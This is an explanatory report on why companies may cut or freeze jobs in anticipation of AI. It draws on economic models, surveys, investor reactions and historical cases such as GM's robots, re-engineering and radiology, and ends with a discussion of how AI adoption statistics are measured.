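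Hiring stops being worthwhile when the chance of AI taking over the job exceeds the worker's yearly surplus divided by the combined cost of hiring and severance, here 12 ÷ 60, or 20%. A smaller surplus lowers this threshold. For a trainee who adds only 103 in the first year, a surplus of 3, it is 5%. Junior hiring could therefore fall first even if AI were no better at junior work than at senior work. Raising the cost of severance from 40 to 100 would lower the threshold from 20% to 10%, so the same belief about AI should produce more hiring freezes in countries where dismissing people is expensive.

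A company that expects AI to reduce its need for staff can shrink without paying severance by not replacing workers who resign. The British firms in *Firm Data on AI* that forecast cuts expected about two-thirds of those cuts to come from slower hiring. Some of the "headcount reductions" that executives reported to the Return on AI Institute may also have been unfilled vacancies.

### The value of waiting

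The calculation is a simple case of a result economists developed for factories and oil fields. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained that a company considering an investment it can't easily reverse also has the option to wait and learn more, which it gives up by investing. A project can therefore be profitable on average and still be worth postponing. The option to wait is usually worth more when the future is more uncertain.

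Hiring is an investment that is hard to reverse, because a company that changes its mind can't recover the hiring cost and has to pay severance. Dismissal is also hard to reverse, because the company has already paid severance and would have to recruit again. Uncertainty about AI should therefore make companies slower to do either. The economist Nicholas Bloom found in *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (2009) that a sudden rise in uncertainty makes firms pause both investment and hiring.

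The American labour market in 2026 looked rather like this. Ryan Nunn, director of research at the Yale Budget Lab, told CFO Brew that finance and insurance firms were adopting AI quickly in a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, and that their hiring had slowed a little as adoption rose. But Nunn saw the same slowdown across the wider labour market. Companies unsure about interest rates or tariffs have the same reason to wait, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of their caution concerns AI.

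Waiting can also become expensive if severance will cost more next year, perhaps because of a new law or a union agreement. A company that is certain about AI is then better off dismissing people now if the later payment would exceed 52 (the 40 it would pay now plus the year's surplus of 12). Long notice periods can make a company seem to act earlier than it does. An employer that must give a year's notice, and is sure that AI will be ready in a year, can announce the cut today and keep the worker's labour until then. Procter & Gamble's target for 2030 could work in a similar way, since announcing a smaller workforce years ahead lets people leave gradually.

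### Whether investors reward the cuts

Executives might accept a loss on each dismissed worker if announcing AI layoffs raised the share price enough. Mark Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed American companies over five years. Ma (2026) reports in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that the average share return on AI layoff announcements was close to zero. The reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of cases, although Block's shares jumped.

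An average near zero suggests that investors did not treat these announcements as clearly good news. They may have already expected the cuts, in which case the share price would have risen earlier. A layoff announcement can also be both good and bad news, because layoffs lower costs but can be a sign of weak sales. An executive can still hope for a jump like Block's, particularly when the companies whose shares barely moved get much less attention.

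Executives may care more about preventing a fall in the share price than about raising it. Ma says that managers who have invested heavily in AI face pressure to show a financial return, and that cutting headcount is a quick way to show one. The analyst Zhao similarly told CFO Brew that executives have to prove that they are spending on AI and that the spending pays off. If investors would have punished a company for spending on AI without showing results, a stock return of zero could still be a success for management. To test this, researchers would need to compare companies that cut staff with similar ones that spent as much on AI and kept their staff.

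A widely repeated CNBC count appears to show that investors dislike AI layoffs. Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026) reports CNBC's finding that 13 of 23 companies that had tied layoffs to AI were trading below their announcement-day price on 15 May 2026. Those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average, with Nike down about 35%, Salesforce about 32% and Fiverr 54%. The Taiwanese site TechNews said in the headline of *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) that investors had stopped believing in such cuts long ago.

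The count is much too weak to support that conclusion. If each share price had been as likely to rise as to fall, 13 or more of 23 would have fallen about one time in three. The 25% also excludes the ten companies whose shares did not fall. If those ten had gained about 33% each, the average change across all 23 would have been zero. The count also isn't adjusted for movements in the market or each company's industry, and it covers a different period for each company. Salesforce and Fiverr both sell services that investors may expect AI to compete with, which could lower their share prices whatever they did with their staff. Fiverr also isn't in the S&P 500, though all 23 companies supposedly are.

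Ma's figures are the better evidence because they measure reactions to the announcements themselves. They suggest that, on average, the hope of a share-price gain was a poor reason to lay people off early, though some executives may still have acted on it.

Ma also describes a cost that the two-year example leaves out. In millions of employee reviews on the website Glassdoor, comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general, and they became more negative after a company announced AI layoffs. Companies whose employees felt better about AI were also more productive. If a company dismissed one worker in ten and the other nine each produced just 1% less, it would lose about another 10 for each person dismissed, nearly doubling the example's loss of 12 when AI is certain to arrive.

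Ma believes that the bad feeling lowers productivity, but low productivity could instead cause the bad feeling, or a company's troubles could cause both, along with the layoffs. People who write reviews may also differ from those who don't. The fall in sentiment after layoffs is easier to accept than the effect on productivity, because employees who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs to AI have an obvious reason to dislike it.

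### Freeing cash for AI

A company may lay off staff early because it wants to use their salaries to pay for AI. Some of the companies Ma studied began layoffs for this reason before they spent heavily on AI, although Ma doesn't say how many. Ma also found that announcements of AI investment and of AI job cuts became more frequent together, but this is weaker evidence because both could have risen as AI became more prominent.

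In the two-year example, dismissal frees no cash if the worker's contribution arrives in the same year as the salary. The company would save 100 in pay but lose 112 in income and pay 40 in severance. The motive makes more sense for people whose work pays off later, such as engineers building next year's product. Suppose the worker's 112 arrives a year after the salary. Dismissing the worker now frees 60 this year (100 − 40). What the company gives up next year depends on AI:

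- If AI takes over, the company loses 112 in income but would have had to pay 40 in severance anyway, so it is 72 worse off. The 60 must earn a return of 20% to make up for that.
- If AI doesn't take over, the company loses the 112 and pays 20 to hire a replacement, so it is 132 worse off. The 60 must earn 120%.

At even odds, the required return is 70%. A company that could borrow at 8% would do far better to borrow and keep the worker. Dismissing workers early to raise cash therefore makes sense only if the company can't borrow enough, its AI project is extraordinarily profitable, or the workers were adding less than they cost. A company leaving a declining product line might meet the last condition, but it would have reason to cut those jobs even without AI.

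Executives may also prefer payroll savings to debt because of how each appears in the accounts. Borrowing adds interest and leaves the wage bill unchanged, while a layoff quickly reduces reported costs, especially if the company excludes restructuring charges from the results it presents. Peter Cappelli told CFO Brew that finance chiefs were "starting to close the open checkbook" on AI. A department that can no longer get extra money for AI may have to take it from its own salary budget, even if borrowing would cost the company less.

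Gartner concluded in May 2026 that AI layoffs may free up budget but don't deliver returns. That fits the example, in which a company can easily raise cash by cutting staff but has difficulty investing it well enough to justify the cut. Gartner was also promoting research for its clients on "people amplification" as the better strategy, so it had some stake in the conclusion.

### Competition between firms

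Managers often justify job cuts by pointing to competitors. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses an economic model to show how competition can push companies to automate more than is good even for their owners. In the model, an industry has *N* identical firms. Each firm decides what share of its tasks to give to AI, and each automated task eliminates one worker's job.

In the model, each task a firm automates saves it *s*, the difference between the wage and the cost of AI. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and integration gets harder with each further task, at a rate *k*. Displaced workers recover part of their income from new jobs or benefits, but they spend less on the industry's products, so the industry loses sales of *ℓ* per automated task. Because the *N* firms share the market equally, the firm that automates bears only *ℓ/N* of that loss, and its competitors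 bear the rest.

A firm choosing for itself weighs its saving against its own share of the lost sales. If the firms could choose together, they would count the whole loss:

*share automated by each firm acting alone = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k*

*share that is best for all firms together = (s − ℓ) ÷ k*

Suppose the wage is 100 and AI costs 30 per task, so *s* is 70. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of lost wages, *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. These proportions are the paper's own illustration. With ten firms and an integration cost *k* of 100, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although all ten would profit most if each automated 35%. Compared with no automation, each firm gains about 1.2 per original worker, instead of the 6.1 it would gain at 35%. At the higher level, lost sales cancel half of what each firm saves, and integration costs use up nearly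 all the rest.

In the model, automating 66.5% is a *dominant strategy*, the best choice for a firm whatever its competitors do. A firm that stopped at 35% would give up part of its own saving and still lose sales because of the other nine firms' automation. Better AI makes the problem worse because each firm also hopes to take customers from its competitors, but these gains cancel out when all of them automate. Of the remedies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on automation removes the excess automation.

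The result depends heavily on how much workers spend on their own industry's products. Half of their income is plausible for the whole economy, but not for most industries. Employees of a business software company, for example, buy almost no business software themselves. If they spent 1% of their income on it, *ℓ* would be 0.7, and the ten firms would exceed the level of automation that was best for them by less than one percentage point. So the trap is more convincing as an account of what many industries could do to each other than of competition between a few software companies.

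The model also can't explain why a firm would cut staff early. It covers a single period and assumes that every firm knows what AI costs and that an automated task produces exactly as much as a human one. In the two-year example, AI can't do the remaining work in the first year, so a firm that dismisses a worker loses 112 in income to save 100 in pay, which makes it a weaker competitor that year.

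Competition gives companies a better reason to start *using* AI early. Steven Grenadier showed in *Option Exercise Games* (2002) that the value of waiting to invest shrinks when competitors may invest first. A company that fears falling behind can buy AI tools, reorganise its data and train people without dismissing anyone. ServiceNow kept its support staff while its competitors were cutting theirs.

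### Copying other companies

Managers who can't judge AI well themselves may learn from what other companies do. Economists call it *herding* when people follow others' decisions over their own information. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, in a separate paper, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how reasonable people can end up doing this.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is ready for a certain job. Each manager runs a private trial that gives the right answer two times out of three. The managers decide one after another, and each can see earlier decisions but not other managers' trial results. When the evidence seems evenly balanced, a manager trusts their own trial.

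If the first two managers cut staff, both of their trials must have gone well. A third manager whose own trial went badly then has two good results and one bad one, which makes the odds two to one that AI is ready. The third manager therefore cuts staff too, and so does every later manager, whatever their own trials show. If AI isn't ready, there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two trials both go well anyway and start this chain. An observer might then count a hundred companies cutting staff because of AI, although their decisions are based on only two trials.

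Managers may also copy each other to protect their reputations. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that managers are blamed less for a mistake others also made, because it looks like bad luck rather than incompetence. A chief executive who cut support staff too early, along with competitors, would therefore have less to explain than one who alone kept a large department and then saw AI succeed.

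Sociologists add that organisations adopt some practices because others regard them as the proper way to run a modern organisation. John Meyer and Brian Rowan made this argument in 1977. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell developed it in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), which predicts that organisations imitate each other most when they understand a technology poorly and their goals are unclear. Adopting such a practice brings *legitimacy*, meaning that investors, employees and the press accept the company as well run, whether or not its work improves.

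Legitimacy can be worth a good deal to the people who make the decision. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) found that large American companies associated with fashionable management techniques, such as total quality management, did not perform better financially, but they were more admired and paid their chief executives more. If AI layoffs bring similar rewards, an executive could gain personally from a cut that costs the company 42 per worker.

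Layoff announcements are weak evidence of how much companies copy each other, because companies in the same industry can all test a better model when it comes out and independently reach the same conclusion in the same month. Researchers could compare companies that use the same AI tools but have different competitors, and check whether those whose competitors announced AI layoffs were more likely to announce their own. So far, most companies have not followed Block, although Jack Dorsey predicted that they soon would.

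### How beliefs affected hiring plans in Germany

*Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) used an experiment to test whether employers change their staffing plans when they learn that AI and other software could do more of the work. The researchers invited everyone on Germany's official register of tax advisers to take part between November 2024 and April 2025, and analysed answers from 1,736. Half of the firms had nine employees or fewer.

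The advisers first estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations could be automated. A randomly chosen control group then saw only their own estimates again. The other participants saw theirs next to figures from the research institute of Germany's employment agency, which put the share at 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Almost all the advisers had guessed too low, and those who saw all four figures raised their estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points on average.

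The researchers chose at random which advisers saw the figures, so they could attribute later differences to the change in beliefs. Advisers who saw the figures expected revenue growth to be 1.6 percentage points higher than the other advisers did, profit growth 2.6 points higher, and wage growth only 0.3 points higher. Their plans to hire and dismiss people over the next three years did not clearly change. Brüll and colleagues also matched participants to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies the participants posted.

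This is compatible with the example, even though a higher chance of automation discourages hiring there, because the threshold for a hiring freeze depends on the worker's surplus. Tax clerks were scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed clerk in 2023. A firm that is turning clients away might gain 40 a year from another clerk instead of 12, and it should then keep hiring until the chance of AI taking over exceeds 67%. Official fee schedules also fix many of the firms' prices, so the firms benefit from higher productivity mainly by serving more clients. Advisers said that clients want personal explanations and confidentiality, which a high score for automatable tasks doesn't measure.

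The experiment also changed beliefs about what computers could already do in 2024, not about when AI would take over the work. The institute's figures measure whether a task can technically be automated, and ordinary accounting software could already do much of a clerk's work. An adviser could therefore accept the 100% figure and conclude that the firm had been using such automation for years. The advisers did become about 5 percentage points more likely to plan staff training, from an already high 76%. So raising employers' estimates of how much work can be automated isn't enough by itself to stop them hiring, at least where labour is short.

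Another German survey, from mid-2026, covered AI and hiring more directly. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, analysed answers from managers at 1,435 firms in manufacturing and the information economy. Most expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years, but 31% expected it to reduce entry-level hiring and 25% expected it to reduce hiring of experienced workers.

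Firms in difficulty were more likely to expect AI to reduce their entry-level hiring. The share was 41.9% among firms whose revenue had fallen in the latest quarter and which expected another fall in the next, compared with 28.5% among firms with mixed or stable revenue. The firms with falling revenue were also nearly three times as likely to expect a substantial reduction (15.5% against 5.6%).

One explanation is that managers blame AI for cuts that poor sales would have caused anyway. They had less reason to do so in a research survey than in an announcement to investors, but they may also have misled themselves. The two-year example offers another explanation, in which AI does affect the decision. When sales fall, an extra worker adds less. If the surplus drops from 12 to 3, the threshold for a hiring freeze drops from 20% to 5%, so a manager who thinks there is a 10% chance of AI taking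 over will hire in a good year and wait in a bad one. Weak demand and the prospect of AI would then both be real causes of the decision to wait.

Growing firms complicate both explanations. The 28.5% excludes the 150 firms whose revenue had risen and which expected it to rise again. Of these, 49% expected no effect on entry-level hiring and 11% an increase, which leaves about 40% expecting a reduction, almost the same share as among the declining firms. Including them raises the 28.5% only to about 30%, because they are few. But if firms were mainly using AI as an excuse for weak sales, growing firms should have used that excuse least. Perhaps some are growing partly because they use AI well, and expect to need fewer juniors for that reason. Rost and Stephany did not plan the revenue comparison in advance and warn against reading it as cause and effect.

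The survey also included an experiment, which suggests that managers' expectations depend on what the job involves. Each manager imagined a lasting need for more entry-level work. They were randomly assigned either standardised work, such as data maintenance, or work that required judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers were clearly less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone when the work required judgment, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Those who often used AI themselves were more willing to choose it for either kind of work, which could mean that experience had convinced them or that people who are enthusiastic about AI use it more.

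All these answers are about plans. The institute that ran the survey asks firms about their headcount and other topics every quarter, so by 2028 researchers should be able to check whether the managers who expected to hire fewer juniors did hire fewer, and whether those whose sales recovered changed their minds.

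## What happened in earlier waves of automation and internet enthusiasm?

General Motors spent billions of dollars on robots in the 1980s, and by 1986 it had the highest costs in the American car industry. In the 1990s, the telephone company Pacific Bell announced 10,000 layoffs before its planners could know how many people the redesigned work would need. After the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, they instead trained more, and they still can't find enough.

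### General Motors and its robots

Roger Smith took over GM in 1981, a year after the company made the second annual loss in its history. He returned from a visit to a Toyota factory convinced that GM had to automate, according to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*. In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, with a planned 4,000 robots. Smith believed robots could "do anything", according to *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a Tuck School of Business case study that puts the cost of the whole strategy at $40 billion to $45 billion.

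That figure probably overstates what GM spent on robots. GM's finance chief said in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion since 1980 on "the automotive business", which would also include new car models and ordinary equipment. The case study says only that most of the money went on factory automation.

The robots of the mid-1980s were not ready to run a factory. GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985 with 260 robots and cost $500 million, according to *GM's Plants*, part of a University of Texas at Austin student project. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* repeats an analyst's account that robots there spray-painted each other and that production lines stopped for hours while technicians fixed the software.

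In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee, compared with 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. This comparison is unfair to GM, which made more than two-thirds of its own parts, while Toyota bought more of its parts from suppliers. The hours of work needed to assemble a car are a better measure, and a GM plant in Fremont, California, offers an unusually good comparison. GM closed the plant in 1982, and it reopened two years later as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota in which Toyota ran production. About 85% of NUMMI's workers had worked at the old plant, but absenteeism fell from around 25% to an average of 2.5%.

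The hours below come from a 1986 study by John Krafcik, as reported in *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’* (Adler, 1992). The adjusted figures account for differences in the cars and welding equipment, among other things.

| Plant | Hours per car | Adjusted hours per car |
|---|---|---|
| GM Fremont, 1978 | 43.1 | 29.1 |
| GM Framingham | 40.7 | 30.8 |
| NUMMI, 1986 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| Toyota Takaoka, Japan | 18.0 | 18.0 |

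Adler's paper gives the adjusted total for the old Fremont plant as 48.5, but its two components (24.2 and 4.9) add up to 29.1. With the corrected total, NUMMI needed about a third fewer hours than the old plant, while the unadjusted figures suggest it needed half as many.

Neither GM plant in the table was one of the company's automated showpieces, so the table shows what Toyota's methods achieved but little about the effect of robots. Adler provides more useful evidence on robots, stating that by 1986 NUMMI was more productive than any other GM plant. The University of Texas at Austin's *Failure Reasons* makes the more cautious claim that NUMMI matched GM's high-tech factories without being high-tech itself. Hamtramck was also only a year old in 1986, and GM was still sorting out its equipment.

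NUMMI had other advantages. It built a Toyota design that was already in production and easy to assemble, and many of its workers had been unemployed for a long time and feared another closure. Krafcik had worked there as a quality engineer. Still, GM got a large improvement from mostly the same workforce without filling the factory with robots, which is strong evidence against Smith's view that labour was the problem and machines were the answer.

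Hamtramck's productivity rose by 65% between 1986 and 1991. The plant manager, Larry Tibbitts, said that removing unproven and misapplied technology had helped, though he gave most of the credit to employees' involvement. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, argued from a study of car plants around the world that new equipment pays off best where workers have the skill and authority to keep improving it. Smith was right that robots would matter, but he expected them to do too much too soon. Car makers eventually handed most welding and painting to robots, while people still do much of the final assembly.

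### Re-engineering and the 10,000 layoffs

Business process re-engineering, the management fashion of the early 1990s, relied on computers that already worked. Its promoters, Michael Hammer, James Champy and Thomas Davenport, told companies to redesign their work from scratch around information technology instead of using computers to speed up old procedures.

Hammer and Champy's favourite example of re-engineering was a real change at Ford, which had employed more than 500 people in North America to pay suppliers' bills, while Mazda needed only a handful. Ford cut the department to about 125 people by abolishing the invoice, according to Heaton in *The Reengineering Is Coming*. However, *Multiple personalities* (1998) points out that Ford had redesigned its parts purchasing as part of a quality programme, and that Hammer and Champy relabelled it as re-engineering.

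By 1994, 69% of American companies had some re-engineering under way, according to a survey cited in Kellogg School of Management's *Business Process Reengineering*. The survey came from CSC Index, Champy's consulting firm, which sold re-engineering services. But a 1996 Louis Harris & Associates poll found a similar share, 60%, and cutting costs was the main reason companies gave.

Around 1994, Davenport was advising Pacific Bell when it announced that re-engineering would eliminate 10,000 jobs. In strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering*, he recalled knowing that the company was "nowhere near the point" of being able to work out how many people it needed. Pacific Bell was planning cuts in anticipation of what re-engineering would do, as companies have since done with AI. Davenport is also one of the two researchers behind the 2026 survey on those AI-related cuts. He recognised the pattern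 from experience, which may also have made him readier to see it.

It is harder to say how many layoffs re-engineering caused. Large American firms announced about 600,000 layoffs in 1993, and Heaton notes that 18 of the 25 biggest downsizings (72%) were at companies pursuing re-engineering. But almost exactly the same share of all companies were pursuing it a year later, so we would expect a figure of about 72% even if re-engineering had no effect on layoffs.

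The well-known failure rate is no more reliable. According to strategy+business, studies found that at least 70% of projects made things worse. Hammer and Champy had themselves estimated that 50% to 70% failed, but a project can miss an ambitious target and still leave the company better off. A project that aimed to halve costs but cut them by only a fifth might count as a failure.

From 1995, all three founders of re-engineering publicly apologised. Hammer said he had been "insufficiently appreciative of the human dimension", and Davenport said he had never imagined that people would lose their jobs because of his ideas. Kippenberger (1998) wrote in *The hiatus of re‐engineering* that the term had become an excuse for job losses, much as critics now say of AI.

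### Companies that added ".com" to their names

In the late 1990s a company could profit from the internet without using it. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that changed to internet-related names between June 1998 and July 1999. Their shares earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what the market's movements would predict) of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement.

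The gain from adding ".com" to a company's name was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet. A new name costs almost nothing and gives investors no information about what the technology can do, so the gain reflected enthusiasm. Cooper and colleagues found no fall in the following months and called the gain permanent, but their sample ended well before internet shares crashed in 2000. A 2005 paper by Cooper, Rau and others found that companies that removed ".com" from their names during the decline gained about 64% over 60 days.

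Investors have been much calmer about AI, and on average they barely reacted to the AI layoff announcements that Mark Ma studied. The comparison is loose, because many of the renamed companies were so small that very little buying could make their shares jump. But the change in fashion after 2000 resembles what happened in 2026, when companies such as Etsy and HubSpot began denying that AI had caused their job cuts.

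### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

In 2016, Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and concluded that hospitals should stop training them. In 2025, he clarified that he had meant only the analysis of images, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

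Hospitals ignored the advice. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,478 training places in March 2026, 5% more than a year earlier. Comparable figures from AuntMinnie (2026) show 1,297 places in 2022. One of those went unfilled, compared with 35 in 2026.

Diagnostic radiology had 15.5% fewer applicants than in 2023, according to data from APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, though there were still about 1.6 for every place. Fear of AI may explain part of the fall, but the data don't show why people chose other specialties.

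The number of practising radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Deena Mousa, whose article Inside Story quotes, puts average pay at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that period, so the real increase was closer to 10%.

Another widely cited shortage has little to do with Hinton's forecast. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging technologists than its size would suggest. Technologists operate the scanners and don't interpret the images. The article's authors run training programmes for such jobs.

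AI did well on the narrow task Hinton had in mind, at least in tests. Models have beaten radiologists on benchmarks since 2017, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025), a summary of Mousa's article. But the models' accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points at other hospitals. Although American regulators had cleared more than 700 models, only 48% of radiologists used any AI.

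By September 2026, AI systems could detect abnormalities, measure tumours and prioritise urgent scans, and some could draft a preliminary interpretation (Wu, 2026, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*). These systems don't always save time. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Imaging Technology News that detection tools can slow doctors down because someone has to sort the true findings from the false ones (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). A study of lung scans covered in *Week in Review* (Yee, 2026) found that AI flagged more nodules without reducing reading time.

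Even a much better system might not have reduced the number of jobs. Radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that, each would have 18% of the week free, and a 22% rise in cases would fill it (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22). Case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In addition, Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Under that rule, a hospital would need radiologists even if AI never made a mistake, so the number of radiologists employed is poor evidence of how well AI reads scans.

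If radiology programmes had followed Hinton's advice and admitted nobody from 2017 to 2021, the United States would now have roughly 5,000 fewer radiologists. Training takes at least five years, so hospitals would have waited until the 2030s to make up the loss, whereas a company that leaves a clerk's job open can usually fill it the next year.

### The productivity paradox and the J-curve

Robert Solow's remark about computers and productivity became known as the *productivity paradox*. Businesses had spent heavily on computers for years, yet output per hour was growing slowly. American productivity growth then picked up sharply in the mid-1990s, and economists credited much of the increase to information technology.

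Factories had gone through a longer version of this with electricity. In the 1880s, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but left everything else where it was, and productivity barely changed. The economic historian Paul David, whose account Heaton summarises, found that managers took about 40 years to give each machine its own motor and lay out the factory to suit the flow of materials. Productivity then surged. A factory owner who dismissed workers in 1890 because he expected electricity to transform manufacturing would have been right about the technology but would have waited decades for the benefit.

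Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why the benefits of a new technology arrive late. Companies first have to redesign work, train people and reorganise data. Most of this investment never appears in their accounts as an asset.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the work around a new system while the other 90 make 90 units. Then all 100 return to production and make 115. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, then rises by 28% from that low, although the new process is only 15% more productive. The statistics leave out the redesign, first as output and later as an input. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software would have made American productivity about 16% higher than the official level by the end of 2017.

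If the firm instead lays off those ten workers at the start, the remaining 90 still make 90 units. Output per worker never drops and payroll falls immediately, but nobody redesigns the work, so the later gain never comes. For the first two years, the firm that only cut jobs therefore looks better than the one learning to use the technology.

Companies can also use the J-curve to excuse waste, because early on a bad investment looks exactly like a good one. In 1985, after four years of heavy spending, GM's internal reports showed that the Japanese cost advantage had not changed. Smith could have said that the gains were still coming. Output at the Hamtramck plant did later follow a J-shaped curve, but partly because the plant removed some of the new technology.

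### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some earlier mistakes have recurred with AI. Pacific Bell and Commonwealth Bank both decided how many jobs to cut before they knew how much work would remain. GM and Hinton both saw what a machine could do at one task and concluded too quickly what it would do to a whole factory or profession. A better demonstration of the technology would not have prevented any of these mistakes.

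AI is improving much faster than GM's robots did. A robot that GM installed in 1985 was much the same machine five years later, whereas a company that subscribes to an AI service can switch to a better model within months. AI may therefore be able to do a job in 2027 that a manager wrongly expected it to do in 2025, without the company buying new equipment.

Trying AI early is also much safer than automating early was for GM, because a company can cancel an AI subscription at the end of the month, while GM could not return its factories. Subscriptions don't make early layoffs safer, though, because a company can't as easily recover the staff it dismissed or what they knew.

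The forty years that electrification took are probably a poor guide to how long AI adoption will take. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to use electricity, whereas AI agents can already write some of the software that connects them to a company's systems. Yet radiology AI was also software, and fewer than half of radiologists used it eight years after it began to win on benchmarks. Those tools were mostly trained to find only a few kinds of abnormality each, so general-purpose agents may spread faster, though someone will still need to accept responsibility for their errors.

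Like news reports of AI reversals, these cases can't show how often such bets fail, because people remember them for what went wrong. Telephone companies replaced most of their operators with automatic switches during the twentieth century, and hardly anyone cites that as a lesson about forecasting. The dot-com study is the exception because Cooper and colleagues collected name changes over a fixed period, including those of forgotten companies. Ma's study of hundreds of AI announcements has the same advantage, but it measures investors' reactions, not whether the AI worked.

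## What do AI adoption figures measure?

About 25% of American businesses used AI in the second half of October 2026, according to a government survey. A year earlier, a survey of executives suggested that 78% of American workers had jobs at firms that used it. Both figures are presented as measures of adoption, but the first is a share of businesses and the second is a share of workers.

### Several quantities with one name

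Suppose a company buys an AI licence for each of its 1,000 employees. In a typical month, 600 of them open the tool, and 120 use it every day. Staff spend 2% of their combined working hours on it. AI also sorts the company's incoming invoices without anyone checking. Depending on the measure, this company's adoption is "yes", 100%, 60%, 12%, 2% or one automated process.

Among adoption figures, the number of licences depends least on what AI can do. A company can buy licences after a good sales presentation, and a discount or an order from the chief executive can quickly raise the number. The number of users is a little more informative because those people have at least tried the tool, but a manager can require them to try it. Daily use is more informative if employees are free to stop.

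Spending depends on prices as well as use, so a price cut can make spending fall while use grows. Some companies count *tokens*, the fragments of text that AI providers charge for. But an agent that fails and tries again uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time.

Among adoption figures, the share of tasks that AI does and the number of processes that run without a person depend most directly on capability. If a system couldn't sort invoices, for example, suppliers would soon complain. But both figures also depend partly on what the company allows AI to do.

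### What the Census Bureau asks

The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million businesses, about 200,000 of them every two weeks. Until autumn 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording covered production, not simple tasks like drafting emails. In November 2025, the bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions" instead. The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

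Nearly all of that jump came from the wording. Under the new question, the rate took almost 11 months to rise another 7 points, from 17.3% to 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which republishes the Census data. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that the new wording raised the rate by only 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing, where a company can easily use AI in its sales office without using it to make anything.

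The bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI (Simon Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). The examples used to include machine learning and voice recognition, and now include marketing, coding and customer service. The unfamiliar name might make some businesses answer no, and the familiar examples might make others answer yes. The next two surveys found rates of 24.2% and 25.0%, so the two effects were either small or cancelled out.

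The release of a better model also hardly changes the rate. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and the rate rose from 23.8% in both September surveys to 24.6% in early October, in line with its earlier growth. A business that already answers yes doesn't raise the rate by switching to a better system.

Small changes in adoption rates can also be misleading. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart showing that adoption among businesses with at least 250 employees had fallen from around 14% to 12%. Under the broader question, the rate for these businesses rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October, according to Willison.

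### Why executives report so much more

The 78% adoption rate comes from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asked executives about AI in November 2025. The Census rate was about 18% at the time. The executive survey weights firms by employment. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each don't, 10% of the firms use AI, but the employment-weighted rate is 91%.

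This matters because large firms use AI more. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. Allen thinks differences in samples and in what the surveys count are probably the main reason for the gap.

However, weighting by employment explains only part of the 60-point gap between the two surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study by Census Bureau economists and others, found that this weighting raised the Census rate by 14 points, from 18% to 32%.

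Question wording probably explains much of the remaining difference. The main European survey shows firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. About five times as many European firms report using AI for any purpose as for production alone. Using that ratio, the St. Louis Fed projected that 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025, twice the rate the Census Bureau found when it broadened its question later that year. A list may remind people of uses they wouldn't otherwise think of as AI.

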